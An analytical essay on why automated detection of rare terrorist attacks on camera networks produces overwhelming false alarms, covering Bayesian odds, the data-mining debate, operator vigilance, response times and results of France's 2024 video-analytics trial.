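Coarse forecasts can guide patrols where attacks are frequent. If 20 of a region's 1,000 cells have an attack each week, a model with 50% recall and 40% precision would flag 25 cells, ten of them correctly. Police who reinforced those 25 cells, 2.5% of the region, would have extra officers in half of the cells with an attack, though not necessarily near the attack itself.

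In a region of the same size with one attack every five weeks, the model would flag ten cells a week at 50% recall and 1% precision. If the police reinforced all ten cells every week for ten weeks, they would have extra officers in the right cell for one of the two attacks and miss the other.

Sustained conflicts suit these models partly because recent attacks help predict the next ones. In Iraq in 2017, for example, there were about 47 attacks a week, and a single organisation carried out nearly half of them. Such a group's bases, supply routes and usual methods seldom change completely from one week to the next. There are also enough attacks to train a model and then test it on later ones.

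In a city where attacks are isolated, the next attacker may have no connection with the last one, and the last attack may have happened ten years ago in another district. A model trained on a handful of attacks is unlikely to add much to what the police already know from the dates of the city's festivals and Christmas markets. Staff might still use its output as a starting probability when they judge a camera alert, but in such a city that probability would be extremely low.

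## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

An alert can raise the estimated probability of an attack tens of thousands of times and still leave an attack very unlikely. Bayes' rule shows this most clearly when written in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Writing the rule once for "attack" and once for "no attack", then dividing the first by the second, cancels the overall probability of an alert and leaves

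odds after an alert = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence from an alert is. The hypothetical detector of abandoned bags in the first section had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, so an alert multiplied the odds by about 88. That turned starting odds of 5 to 995 into 4 to 9, which matches the detector's four correct alerts and nine false ones.

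### A city with 1,000 cameras

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city runs an attack detector on 1,000 cameras. The software checks each camera once a minute for an attack or the final preparations for one, which adds up to 525.6 million checks a year. The city has one attack a decade, which is detectable for one minute on one camera. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

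This would be a very good detector. Each camera would raise a false alarm about once every ten weeks, whereas the pose detector tested on the NWPU Campus videos raised about 200 alerts per hour of footage.

Attacks average 0.1 a year, so the starting odds of an attack are 0.1 to 525.6 million, or about 1 to 5.3 billion. An alert multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.00001 = 90,000, which raises them to about 1 to 58,400.

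Counting the alerts gives the same answer. The system raises 5,256 false alarms a year, about 14 a day, and one true alert every 11 years.

Better recall would hardly help, because even a detector that never missed an attack would raise 52,560 false alarms for each true alert. For one alert in ten to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5 in a billion, or less than one false alarm a year from the whole network. To show with 95% confidence that a detector met that rate, testers would have to run it on nearly four years of footage from all 1,000 cameras without a single false alarm.

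The example counts every minute separately, but software that mistakes a bin for a crouching person will probably do so again a minute later. The Comité d'évaluation found that one maintenance worker or piece of station equipment could set off many alerts. The Paris metro therefore set a minimum gap of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same camera and zone. If the invented city's false alarms came in runs of ten minutes and the system merged each run into one alert, staff would receive about 526 false alarms a year. That is a tenth as many, but still about 5,840 for each true alert.

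### The argument over data mining

The same arithmetic applied to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that proposed, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to search records such as card purchases and travel bookings for signs of terrorism. In January 2003, a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery warned senators that even if the system were 99.9% accurate, checking everyone in the country monthly could wrongly identify three million people a year.

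Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, replied that this total could be up to ten times too high, because the software would tend to make mistakes about the same people every month. They also thought the critics had assumed an unrealistically simple system that checks each person once, in isolation, and gives a yes or no.

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argue against searching for terrorists by statistical pattern because attacks are too few and too different from one another to provide a pattern, and because a search of the whole population will mostly find innocent people. They cite a calculation by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, in which a 99% accurate system looking for the 19 hijackers of September 11 among nearly 300 million people would wrongly flag about three million.

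Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Shortly after the attacks, Asher searched its records for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. They treat this as a failure because more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks.

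The result is more impressive than they acknowledge. A random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have contained no hijackers, and Asher's contained them at about 66,000 times the rate in the population. If he had produced it before the attacks, investigators could have checked every name. The better objection is that Asher chose his criteria after the hijackers' backgrounds were known, so the list doesn't show that the same method would have found them in advance or would find the next group.

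The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) also judged automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. Companies can detect consumer fraud because they have many examples and constantly correct their systems, but little is known about which patterns indicate terrorism. The council thought observing behaviour should be at most a first screen, and the experts disagreed about whether it was ready even for that. According to ASIS International's *Terrorists Slip Past TSA's Scientifically Untested Behavioral Threat Detection Program* (2010), the council also gave examples of innocent people who might look suspicious, such as a traveller fidgeting because of back pain or lying to hide an affair.

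The council found little evidence that agencies had evaluated such programmes effectively, and recommended that they do so before deploying them. The TSA had already begun using SPOT, its programme for observing airline passengers, without first validating its scientific basis, as GAO reported in 2010.

Few participants disputed the basic arithmetic. In a statement to a Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) defended data mining against Jonas and Harper but agreed that even a very accurate test for something extremely rare will produce mostly false positives. In Taipale's example, a 99.9% accurate search for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people finds 2,997 of them and flags about 300,000 innocent people. Taipale answered that a sensible agency would start with a group at higher risk, check people in stages and attach no serious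 consequence to the first flag. Each of these points also applies to cameras.

### Starting with better odds

A camera network can start with a higher-risk group by running the detector only at certain times and places. Suppose the invented city switches it on only during 200 hours of large events a year, and half of the city's attacks happen then. The starting odds of an attack in a monitored hour rise about 22-fold, but the detector cannot catch the other half of the attacks.

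Specific intelligence can raise the starting odds far more. Suppose the police have information that implies a 10% chance of an attack at a market one evening, and 20 cameras film the market for five hours. At one decision per camera per minute, the detector makes 6,000 decisions, so the starting odds for each are 0.1 to 6,000, or 1 to 60,000. At those odds, an alert from the same detector is more likely to be true than false.

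| Where the detector runs | Starting odds | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 cameras, all year | 1 to 5.3 billion | 58,400 |
| 1,000 cameras, 200 hours of large events | 1 to 240 million | 2,670 |
| 20 cameras, one evening, 1% chance of an attack | 1 to 600,000 | 6.7 |
| 20 cameras, one evening, 10% chance of an attack | 1 to 60,000 | 0.67 |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because they are based on the same false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 even in a packed market, where people block one another from view and there are more of them to misjudge. But even at ten times that rate, about one alert in eight in the last row would be real.

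This is the best case for using attack detection, but it rarely applies. The police seldom know the place and evening of a planned attack, and when they do, they may prefer to close the market, as they did in Trier. The software would help most when a warning was specific enough for the police to direct the cameras but too weak to justify cancelling the event.

Jonas and Harper recommend following up existing intelligence by tracing the contacts of people already under suspicion. In late August 2001, two of the future hijackers were on a US government watchlist, and one of them was listed in the San Diego phone book. The FBI assigned the search for the other to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before and had 30 days to open a case. With these two names, investigators had far better odds of finding terrorists than any search of the general population could have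 given them, but they did too little to follow up.

### Checking an alert twice

A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of true alerts and only 1% of false ones. It then multiplies the odds that an alert is real by another 90, and the city's 5,256 false alarms a year fall to about 53, or 649 for each true alert. With a third, equally accurate and independent check, about one alert in eight would be real. Each added check also rejects some true alerts, so recall falls from 90% to 81% after the second check and 73% after the third.

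Now suppose the second check is another program analysing the same picture, and it confirms 50% of the false alarms instead of 1% because the glare or odd camera angle that misled the first program often misleads it too. The second check then multiplies the odds that an alert is true by only 1.8, and the city still has about 32,400 false alarms for each true alert. Agreement between two programs is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has measured how often both are wrong about the same alert. A steward who walks over and talks to the person adds a different kind of information, and will probably share fewer of the software's mistakes.

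Jensen and colleagues tested a second check in a simulation of 1,000 groups of five people, where 2% of the groups were terrorist cells. Software gave everyone a noisy suspicion score, and a second pass averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. An innocent person with an unusually high score usually had contacts with low ones, which pulled the average down. The second pass was more accurate at every threshold, even though half of people's contacts were outside their own group.

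In a simpler version of the model, where everyone's contacts are exactly the other four members of their group, averaging the five scores would cut the false-positive rate at 90% recall from 41% to about 2%. But even if one person in 10,000 were a terrorist, only about one flagged person in 210 would be a terrorist. Jensen and colleagues consider one in 10,000 to be above even extremely high estimates for the United States.

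They also acknowledge that the method has "almost no advantage" against attackers who have no contact with one another, and that it requires the initial errors to be unrelated to who knows whom. Friends and relatives tend to resemble each other, so software that wrongly suspects one of them may suspect them all, and averaging would then seem to confirm the mistake. Street cameras also usually can't show who a person's contacts are.

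*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that a system can still flag innocent people by chance when it combines many weak signs. Suppose it monitors 1,000 signs, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each one. The probability that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who shows any 15 of the 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 4,400, because there are so many ways to choose the 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226.

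Pollanen's example doesn't quite support the conclusion that beyond a certain scale no change of threshold can prevent this failure. If the signs were independent, requiring 20 of them instead of 15 would cut the expected number of innocent people flagged from 226 to about 0.3. In practice, though, signs are correlated. Someone who works nights at a station will linger, return repeatedly and enter closed areas, showing several signs for one innocent reason. The calculation also leaves out attackers, yet a list of 226 people would be very useful if it reliably included the attacker and worthless if it omitted him.

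The model is more convincing about unequal surveillance. Pollanen compares two districts of 100,000 innocent people, where a system monitors 100 signs and flags anyone who shows at least three. In the lightly watched district, each sign has a 0.5% chance of appearing, and the system flags about 1,400 people. In the heavily watched district, the chance is 2%, and the system flags about 32,300. Raising the threshold to five signs would cut these false alarms to about 17 and 5,300, but the ratio between the districts would grow from about 23 to about 300.

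### What a false alarm costs

A check can be worth making even if it almost never finds anything. If each check of the screen by an operator costs €5, the hypothetical city spends about €26,000 a year on checks, or €292,000 for each true alert. That is cheap if true alerts have a reasonable chance of preventing deaths.

The most a city should spend on responding to an alert is

probability that it is real × chance that the response works × harm averted

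Suppose a successful response would avert €100 million of harm and one response in ten to a real attack succeeds. The city should then spend up to €171 per alert (€100 million × 0.1 ÷ 58,401). That easily covers checking the screen and would probably cover sending a steward who is already nearby. If only one response in 1,000 succeeded, the limit would fall to €1.71, and even checking the screen would cost too much. Such a low success rate is plausible for an attack that becomes visible only seconds before it begins.

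Besides paying operators to check alarms, the city would have to pay for the software. At €500 per camera, that would cost €500,000 a year, or about €5.6 million for each true alert. The system pays for itself if a true alert has a one-in-ten chance of success, which makes it worth €10 million, but not if the chance is one in twenty, which makes it worth €5 million. A city that already ran the software to detect overcrowding could reasonably ignore most of this cost, but would still have to count the time and attention that 14 false alarms a day take from the operators' other work.

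By the same reasoning, an unchecked alert does not justify a drastic response. If an evacuation costs €100,000, evacuating after every alert would mean about 14 evacuations a day and cost €526 million a year. Given the harm and success rate above, an evacuation is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is at least 1%. To reach that level, the operator would have to see something that multiplies the odds of an attack by about 590, such as a clearly visible weapon.

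Armed stops can cause harm that is hard to measure in money. Suppose that one in 10,000 seriously injures an innocent person. If officers made an armed stop after every alert, they would seriously injure about six innocent people for each true alert, and nearly 60 for each attack they prevented. They would also frighten thousands of others.

Jonas and Harper use advertising to make a similar distinction. A shop can afford to post leaflets to people who mostly ignore them, because each wasted leaflet costs about a dollar. An investigation costs far more and intrudes on someone's life. Taipale partly concedes this point by setting the condition that a first flag should have no serious consequences, but thinks data mining can still be worthwhile because it shows agencies where to use their staff.

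Jonas and Harper disagree more sharply with Taipale about when a pattern can justify a police stop. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed an officer to question and pat down men who seemed to be planning to rob a shop. Jonas and Harper read this as requiring behaviour that fits a crime and doesn't fit any common innocent activity. Taipale replies that the court has upheld stops based on drug-courier profiles in at least six cases, and that the test is how strongly the signs point to a crime. An unchecked alert with odds of 1 to 58,400 should fail either test.

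Real cost estimates are much less certain than these invented ones. In 2012, the TSA analysed the return on its spending on behaviour detection officers and concluded that they were integral to airport screening. GAO found that the analysis did not fully support its assumptions about how often attacks would occur or how much harm each would do. The estimated benefit is proportional to both numbers, so doubling both would quadruple it.

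### Why a trial can't measure recall for attacks

The calculations so far assume a recall of 90%, but an ordinary trial could not confirm that figure for real attacks. In the invented city, a one-year trial has about a 90% chance of containing no attack, in which case a perfect detector and a useless one would get the same result.

False alarms are much easier to measure than detection of attacks, because every ordinary day provides more data. In one week, the city's system would produce about ten million decisions and about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about 20%. A supplier can therefore have good evidence that its system rarely raises false alarms without having any evidence that it detects attacks.

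Even an unbroken run of successes proves less than it seems to. If a detector catches all of n independent attacks, the 95% lower bound on its recall is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If the system detected all of the first ten attacks, the lower bound on its recall would be 74%, as in the earlier example of ten recordings. A single miss would reduce that to about 61%. To show a recall of at least 90%, the city would need 29 detections out of 29, which would take 290 years at one attack a decade. Over that time, the software, the cameras and the attackers' methods would all change.

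Misses often come to light only later, if at all. Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not be Effective Says GAO* (2010) reported that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had travelled through US airports without the behaviour-detection programme identifying them. This doesn't show that the programme's recall was zero. These travellers may not have passed an officer, or may have been making ordinary journeys with nothing to detect, and nobody knows how many other plotters passed through.

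Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since a government may not publish its successes or failures. Harper said in written answers to the Senate in 2007 that secrecy made it hard to judge how effective government data mining was.

In the French trial, recall was hard to measure even for common events, because the operators rarely had the staff to look for events the software had missed. The national railway instead checked incidents reported to its control centre, but found none that the software should have detected on the cameras in the trial. Overcrowding was a problem at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set up to measure density covered the affected area.

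The Paris police did not systematically check for misses. When the Comité d'évaluation visited an Olympic venue at Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols entering a closed zone. At the committee's request, the police checked whether the software had missed any others that day and found none. The check was useful and apparently easy, but two detections out of two give a lower bound of only 22% on the detection rate.

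Staged tests, which the committee had wanted, can provide the missing numbers for events that staff can reproduce. If a station's staff left 300 bags at different times of day and the software detected 270, the software's estimated recall for such bags would be 90%, give or take about three percentage points. Repeating the test in rain, at night and in dense crowds would show which conditions reduce recall. If control room staff didn't know when the test was happening, it could also measure how long a response took and how often someone ignored a correct alert.

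Such a test measures recall only for the events that the testers stage. A bag left by an employee can look exactly like a bag containing a bomb, so good results with staged bags would apply fairly well to real ones. Good results with staged hostile reconnaissance would apply much less well, because nobody knows whether an employee pretending to study a station behaves as an attacker would. Taipale defends exercises in which specialists play the attackers, arguing that they can draw on earlier plots and current intelligence. That makes the exercises more realistic, but it also limits them to methods that the authorities already know.

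Staged events cannot show how often real attacks happen, and precision measured on a day full of them would be much too high. Testers should measure recall on the staged events and the false-positive rate on ordinary footage, using the same threshold for both, and then combine the two with a separate estimate of how rare attacks are.

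## What happens after an alert

The detector in the hypothetical city raises about 58,400 false alerts for every true one, which comes about once every 11 years. The true alert can prevent harm only if an operator believes it and someone reaches the scene in time.

### Missing what rarely appears

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2005. Their observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

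Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so part of the gap may exist because the rare ones were harder to see.

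Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying one was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably too high, but the direction of the shift seems reliable.

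The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. That is a problem for control rooms, because an operator who checks an alert usually finds out within a minute or two that it was false. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, whereas about 0.002% of the alerts in the invented city are true. If five operators shared the work equally, each would see a true alert about once every 55 years, and nobody has measured how well people recognise something that rare.

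Most of these studies used still images. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, found the same effect when people continuously watched a changing display, a task closer to monitoring camera feeds.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) greatly reduced the misses by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that many were hasty responses. Control room operators can usually replay the footage, so they can correct some of their mistakes too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people at intervals whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering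 accounted for most of the effect. If that is right, an alert should help simply by bringing the operator's attention back to the screen.

Inserting known targets also helps. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that such tests improved the detection of rare targets, but mainly those that resembled the inserted ones. Staged events could therefore keep operators alert to abandoned bags and intrusions, but would help them less in detecting hostile reconnaissance, which is hard to stage realistically.

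### Ignoring alerts and deferring to them

Camera operators miss a lot when they work without software. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 full-time camera operators and 31 novices. Together they detected half of the behaviours they were looking for and raised many false alarms. They had only one video to watch, whereas a survey cited in *Looking for trouble* found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator in 11 British control rooms. Software that brings the right camera to an operator's attention could improve on this performance even if the operator sometimes misjudges the picture.

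The improvement shrinks if operators stop taking alerts seriously. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport screeners check simulated X-ray images with the help of an explosives detector. When the detector wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and had a precision of 30%, the screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on difficult targets. The invented city's detector has a precision about 17,500 times lower. If its operators also ignored half of the true alerts, the whole system's recall would fall from 90% to 45%.

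Compliance doesn't fall steadily as false alarms increase, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings from both a more reliable and a less reliable system, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different false-alarm rates. Ignoring alerts is a fairly reasonable habit when almost all of them are false, but it becomes a problem when the operator stops looking at the picture before dismissing them.

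Even when an operator checks a false alarm, it may do more harm than taking up a few seconds. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave professional screeners a simulated explosives detector that sometimes drew a red frame around a harmless part of a bag. When it did, screeners missed more knives elsewhere in the bag.

People can also trust software too much, and the best evidence comes from face matching. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people tended to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong. In the paper's own experiment, volunteers saw the answers of a system that was right about all 160 pairs of faces, but none matched its perfect score because they overruled some correct answers.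 *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that participants failed to correct the system's rare errors and also rejected some of its correct decisions. An operator who checks every alert is therefore a weaker safeguard than the legal texts imply.

The French alerts don't include a score showing how confident the software is, and adding one might help. In Mueller and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw only a yes-or-no answer became overconfident about difficult pairs, although they were as accurate overall as those who saw a score. In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) found that reliable information about the system's confidence reduced operators' workload in a simulated control room.

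For attack detectors, ignoring alerts looks like the bigger risk, because operators will learn from experience that the alerts are false. Deferring to alerts matters more when an alert carries a frightening label such as "weapon" and the operator has only seconds to decide. Both judgements rest mostly on studies in airports and laboratories. In 2014, *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* described research on how well people monitor security cameras as scarce, and the more recent studies above have done little to change that.

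### The time available

A response can prevent an attack only if

time from the first visible sign to the first harm > detection + verification + dispatch + arrival

The following times are invented, and fairly generous to the system.

| Step | Steward nearby | Armed patrol a few streets away |
|---|---:|---:|
| The software raises an alert | 5 s | 5 s |
| The operator checks the picture | 30 s | 30 s |
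| The control room decides and calls | 30 s | 60 s |
| The responder arrives | 60 s | 240 s |
| Total | 2 min 5 s | 5 min 35 s |

Detection takes only five seconds of either total, so faster software would barely change them. Moving the patrol closer would save far more time. The steward arrives sooner than the patrol and can speak to someone or start moving people away, but can't be expected to stop an armed attacker.

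Several recent attacks ended within such times. The Westminster attack of March 2017 lasted 82 seconds, according to the police, and ended when an officer already at Parliament shot the attacker. In Nice, the truck drove through the crowd for about four minutes before police on the seafront killed the driver. According to evidence at the inquests, the London Bridge attack of June 2017 lasted just under ten minutes, and armed officers arrived about eight minutes after the first emergency call. An alert at the first moment of violence couldn't have prevented any of these attacks, though it might have shortened the one at London Bridge.

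An automated alert would probably have saved little time, because witnesses phone the police quickly. Suppose software detects people running after ten seconds, an operator takes another 30 to confirm the alert, and the first emergency call gets through at 60 seconds. The police then gain 20 seconds. On a quiet road at night, with nobody there to call, the gain could be several minutes. *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents* likewise argues that automatic detection can speed up the response to crashes, which traffic operators confirm by camera.

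Longer attacks give police more time to respond to an alert. Norway's 22 July Commission found in its 2012 report that the shooting on the island of Utøya lasted more than an hour. But the main difficulty there was getting armed officers to the island by boat, which a camera alert would not have solved.

Prevention is most plausible when there are visible signs well before the attack. At the Manchester Arena, Salman Abedi spent nearly an hour in the foyer on his last visit. A warning about him came early enough for every step in the table to be completed, but it never reached the control room.

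Verification can use up a few minutes, however. Earlier on the day of the Utøya shooting, the same man left a van containing a bomb outside government offices in Oslo, where it stood for about eight minutes. According to the commission, security guards had learned of the wrongly parked van, and one of them was still examining camera footage of it when the bomb exploded. They had no reason yet to treat it as anything worse than a parking offence, and an alert reading "vehicle in forbidden area" would have added little to what they knew.

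### A perfect detector

In *Operational effectiveness of suicide-bomber-detector schemes*, Kaplan and Kress (2005) asked how much a city would gain from sensors that detected every bomber within range and never raised a false alarm. They also assumed the sensors were cheap, hidden and placed without wasteful overlap. They modeled this best case in a street grid and an open plaza, with attackers on foot who choose unguarded places at random.

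A warning counted as timely only if it came at least ten seconds before the explosion. In a scenario where the explosion came an average of one minute after the attacker arrived, detecting 80% of attackers in time required sensors at about 80% of street intersections, or coverage of about 93% of the plaza. Covering that much of a plaza 500 metres square required 150 sensors.

Detection was only the first part of their calculation:

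expected benefit = probability of timely detection × harm prevented by the response

Even perfect sensors would improve only detection, not the chance of stopping an attacker once detected. If the sensors detect 80% of attackers in time and half of the attempts to stop them succeed, the system prevents 40% of the attacks. The available emergency responses were unreliable, and some could make matters worse. Kaplan and Kress concluded that widespread deployment of sensors would not reliably reduce casualties, and that relaxing any of their assumptions would further weaken the case for it.

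They recommended spending on intelligence instead, pointing out that Israel had stopped the great majority of planned suicide bombings by arresting the plotters or destroying bomb-making workshops. This part of the argument is weaker because they didn't model the cost of intelligence work or how many more attacks would be prevented by doing more of it. They also accepted that good detectors could be useful at checkpoints, where staff are waiting to act on an alarm.

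Sensor technology has improved since 2005. *An Integrated Fusion Engine for Early Threat Detection Demonstrated in Public-Space Trials* describes a trial of remote detectors with volunteers. But better sensors only bring actual performance closer to what Kaplan and Kress had already assumed. Behaviour-analysis software is further from that assumption, since it has to infer danger from how someone moves.

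In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) similarly concluded that an airport system that is extremely good at picking out high-risk passengers may hardly reduce the chance of a successful attack if the search that follows is inadequate.

### Deterrence and displacement

Cameras could also prevent attacks by deterring attackers, even if nobody responds to an alert. The evidence from ordinary crime is modestly encouraging. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, pooled 76 evaluations and found about 13% less crime where cameras had been installed than in comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks and for vehicle and property crime, but they found no significant effect on violent crime. Kaplan and Kress had written earlier that England's public cameras failed both to deter crime and to reassure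 people, but they relied on a single Home Office evaluation.

A car thief plans to get away and has good reason to fear being identified. Terrorist attacks are planned too, unlike a drunken fight, but identification afterwards means little to an attacker who expects to die or wants to be known. To be deterred, such a person would have to believe that the cameras could lead to an interception in time, and the times above make that hard to promise. Kaplan and Kress note that suicide bombers have repeatedly attacked openly defended targets.

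Their model also assumed hidden sensors, which can't deter anyone who doesn't know about them. Visible sensors might deter attackers, but attackers can also plan around them, so a city can't count the full benefits of both concealment and deterrence.

Protection may simply move an attack elsewhere. Venema cites research which found that the security perimeter around central Belfast during the Northern Ireland conflict displaced attacks instead of preventing them. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The evidence on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime prevention and found displacement in about a quarter of the cases they examined. Benefits spread to nearby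 places about as often.

Displacement can still help, since the alternative attack may be less harmful or give the police more time. But a year without attacks in a monitored square is poor evidence of success unless someone has also checked the surrounding city.

If attackers change their methods, footage of past attacks also becomes a worse guide for software that learns from it, and attacks are so rare that the developers may not notice until the next one. However, changing a plan takes an attacker time and may require help, which creates more chances for someone to report it. Martonosi and Barnett even argue that attackers' ability to test a screening system can sometimes reduce the danger, presumably because someone flagged on a trial run may give up.

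### Barriers

A bollard stops a car whether the driver is attacking, drunk or ill. Nobody has to recognise the driver's intention, so the rarity of attacks doesn't lead to false alarms. The barrier is already in place, so the time budget needs no allowance for an operator to respond or a patrol to arrive. European cities rely heavily on such measures. Diario de Navarra's *Bolardos, altavoces, drones... Europa blinda sus mercados navideños ante la amenaza terrorista* (2026) reported in November that they were protecting Christmas markets with bollards, loudspeakers and drones.

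Martonosi and Barnett similarly found that better screening of everyone might prevent more attacks than better selection of suspects, according to INFORMS's *To Prevent Terror Attacks, Strengthen Airport Screening of All Travelers*.

Barriers have drawbacks. They obstruct deliveries, can delay ambulances and don't protect against bombs or knives, and a city can't put them around every pavement. They also work only if they are in place. When a driver killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, the city was still replacing the street's bollards. But officials can check beforehand whether a barrier is standing and test what weight of vehicle it will stop, so they don't have to wait years for an attack to find out how well it works.

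## What field trials have found

Testing surveillance software properly requires live cameras and staff who have other work to do. France ran such a trial in 2024 and early 2025 under the law it had passed for the Paris Olympics, and the published figures show what happened to thousands of alerts.

The Paris police, the railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part in the French trial. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review for the French Senate's law committee, counts 47 deployments at about 30 events. These used about 800 cameras in some 70 places and cost about €0.9 million. The interior ministry chose the software, so the Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used a program by Wintics, while Cannes used one by Videtics. The software ran for 29 days during the Olympics and Paralympics, but most other events lasted only two or three days.

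The state's evaluation committee had an independent chair, Christian Vigouroux, but its members included the bodies that used the software. Each of those bodies counted its own alerts by its own criteria. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet used to the system.

### Correct alerts and useful alerts

The Comité d’évaluation published the following counts. The percentages show precision.

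| User and event | Type of alert | Alerts | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RATP, Olympics | Closed area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | High density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | High density | 401 | 359 (90%) | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 (100%) | – |
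| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 (57%) | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 (100%) | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | All four types | 431 | 386 (90%) | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | – | 0 |

The four users meant different things by a useful alert, so the Paris police's 13% in the last column is not directly comparable with RATP's 0.7%. RATP counted the alerts that operators passed to the security control room. SNCF counted objects that deserved a check, and the Paris police counted alerts that led the command room to take some action. Cannes reported only that no alert had required an officer on the ground.

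Even so, the gap between correct and useful alerts is very large. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, and three quarters of them were correct, but only 14 were useful, or one in 149. The reason becomes clearer when the useful share is split in two:

useful share = precision × share of correct alerts that are useful

For people in closed areas of the metro, the useful share is 0.79 × 0.009, or 0.7%. Error-free software would have raised it only to 0.9%, because staff had no reason to call the control room about 1,211 of the 1,222 people the software correctly detected. RATP attributes this to the many security and event teams already in its stations.

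SNCF's software produced 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false alarms. It mistook station furniture for luggage in 94 cases, and puddles, reflections or patches of light in another 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. Perfect image recognition would have raised the useful share of alerts from 8% to 21%, with cleaning equipment still accounting for the other 79%.

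The committee calls an alert about a puddle a "technical" false alarm and one about a cleaner's bucket an "operational" one. A supplier can reduce technical false alarms by training the software on more pictures of the station. Operational ones are harder to remove that way, because the software has followed its settings correctly. The station has to change the settings, for example by switching the analysis off while maintenance teams work. SNCF's operators had to wait for a representative of the interior ministry before they could disable a camera or redraw a detection zone.

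SNCF's settings seem to have improved with practice. In 23 days of preparation before the Games, 66% of its 662 alerts were false. Over 56 days of operation at six events, it received 1,552 alerts, or about 28 a day from all its connected cameras, and at least 56% were correct.

However, the figures from the railway, SNCF, are slightly inconsistent. It counted 660 correct alerts for people in closed areas over all six events, which should have included the Olympics. For the Olympics alone, it reported that more than 80% of 989 alerts were correct, which means at least 792. At most 107 of those concerned objects or dense crowds, leaving at least 685 for closed areas, more than the total for all six events. SNCF may have classified alerts differently in the two counts.

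### Cannes

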